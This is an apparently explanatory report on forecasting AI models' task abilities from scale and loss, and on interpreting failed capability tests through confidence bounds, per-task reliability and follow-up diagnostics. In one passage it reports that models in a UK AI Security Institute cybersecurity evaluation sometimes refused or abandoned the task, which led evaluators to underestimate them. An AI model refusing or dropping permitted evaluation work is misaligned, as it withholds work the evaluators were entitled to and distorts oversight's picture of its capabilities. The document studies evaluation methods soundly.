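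The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On questions about conversations, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code. Details of the test mattered too. As loss improved, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but improved smoothly in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

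These results come from two existing collections of models and describe current practice, so better techniques might make more tasks predictable. Some tasks also looked unpredictable because the range of models was too narrow. Accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions had no visible trend in one study but did in the other, which covered a wider range of losses. A forecaster still can't assume that a new task will be among the predictable 39 per cent.

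*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause of the irregularity in multiple-choice tests, which is that scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. The researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation. The correlation was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions in one science benchmark when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they compared this probability only with those of the other listed options, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong.

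Accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong options on each question. These movements don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options' probabilities.

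This explanation doesn't apply to PassUntil, which samples the model's answers at random. The success rate then depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong ones. But many users and benchmarks take the model's most probable answer, and in that case a small change in a rival answer's probability can turn a failure into a success.

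More recent work suggests that part of the problem is careless measurement, because poorly tuned small models can hide a regular trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They could not see a reliable relationship between size and loss with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of larger models.

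That result concerns loss, so predicting success on a task also requires linking loss to ability. Other researchers have found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, and Lourie and colleagues assume this is true. Patel and colleagues, however, cite evidence that models with similar losses can differ sharply in ability. Even if the assumption is correct, a developer can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has yet reached.

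### What a failed test shows

If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent success rate would fail all 100 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time. This limit applies only to that model with the same prompt, tools, time limit and grading method.

For a widely used model, an upper limit of 3 per cent may not be reassuring. If the true success rate were 0.1 per cent, 100 attempts would all fail about 90 per cent of the time, but a million attempts by users would produce about 1,000 successes.

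It also matters whether the 100 attempts were at one task or at 100 different ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* treats each task as having its own success probability. A model that always solves 2 per cent of tasks and never solves the others has the same average success rate as a model with a 2 per cent chance on every task. If a user can try each task 100 times, the first model still solves 2 per cent of the tasks, but the second solves about 87 per cent.

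Some failures have little to do with the ability under test. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. It also describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK AI Security Institute underestimated models because they sometimes refused the task or stopped working on it. Evaluators should therefore read the records of failed attempts before counting the failures as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

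Further tests can show what the model lacks.

| Further test | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start each step with the earlier ones completed | It can do that step | That step alone may explain the failure |
| Give it the intermediate result | It probably could not find or use that result by itself | A later step is also a problem |
| Try other prompts and ask for written steps | The first prompt hid the ability | Prompting is less likely to be the obstacle |
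| Fine-tune it on other combinations of the same parts | A small amount of training can supply the link | It may lack a part, or need more training |

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal it, so the last test is more informative if evaluators also give the same training to a weaker model or an earlier checkpoint. If that model then does as well as the original, the training probably taught most of the skill.

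The strongest evidence that a model is far from succeeding is repeated failure on several separate steps, with different prompts and after fine-tuning. A model that passes every step but fails the whole task may need very little more to succeed. For example, Ramesh and colleagues' small transformer needed only ten examples of chained functions in addition to practice on single functions.
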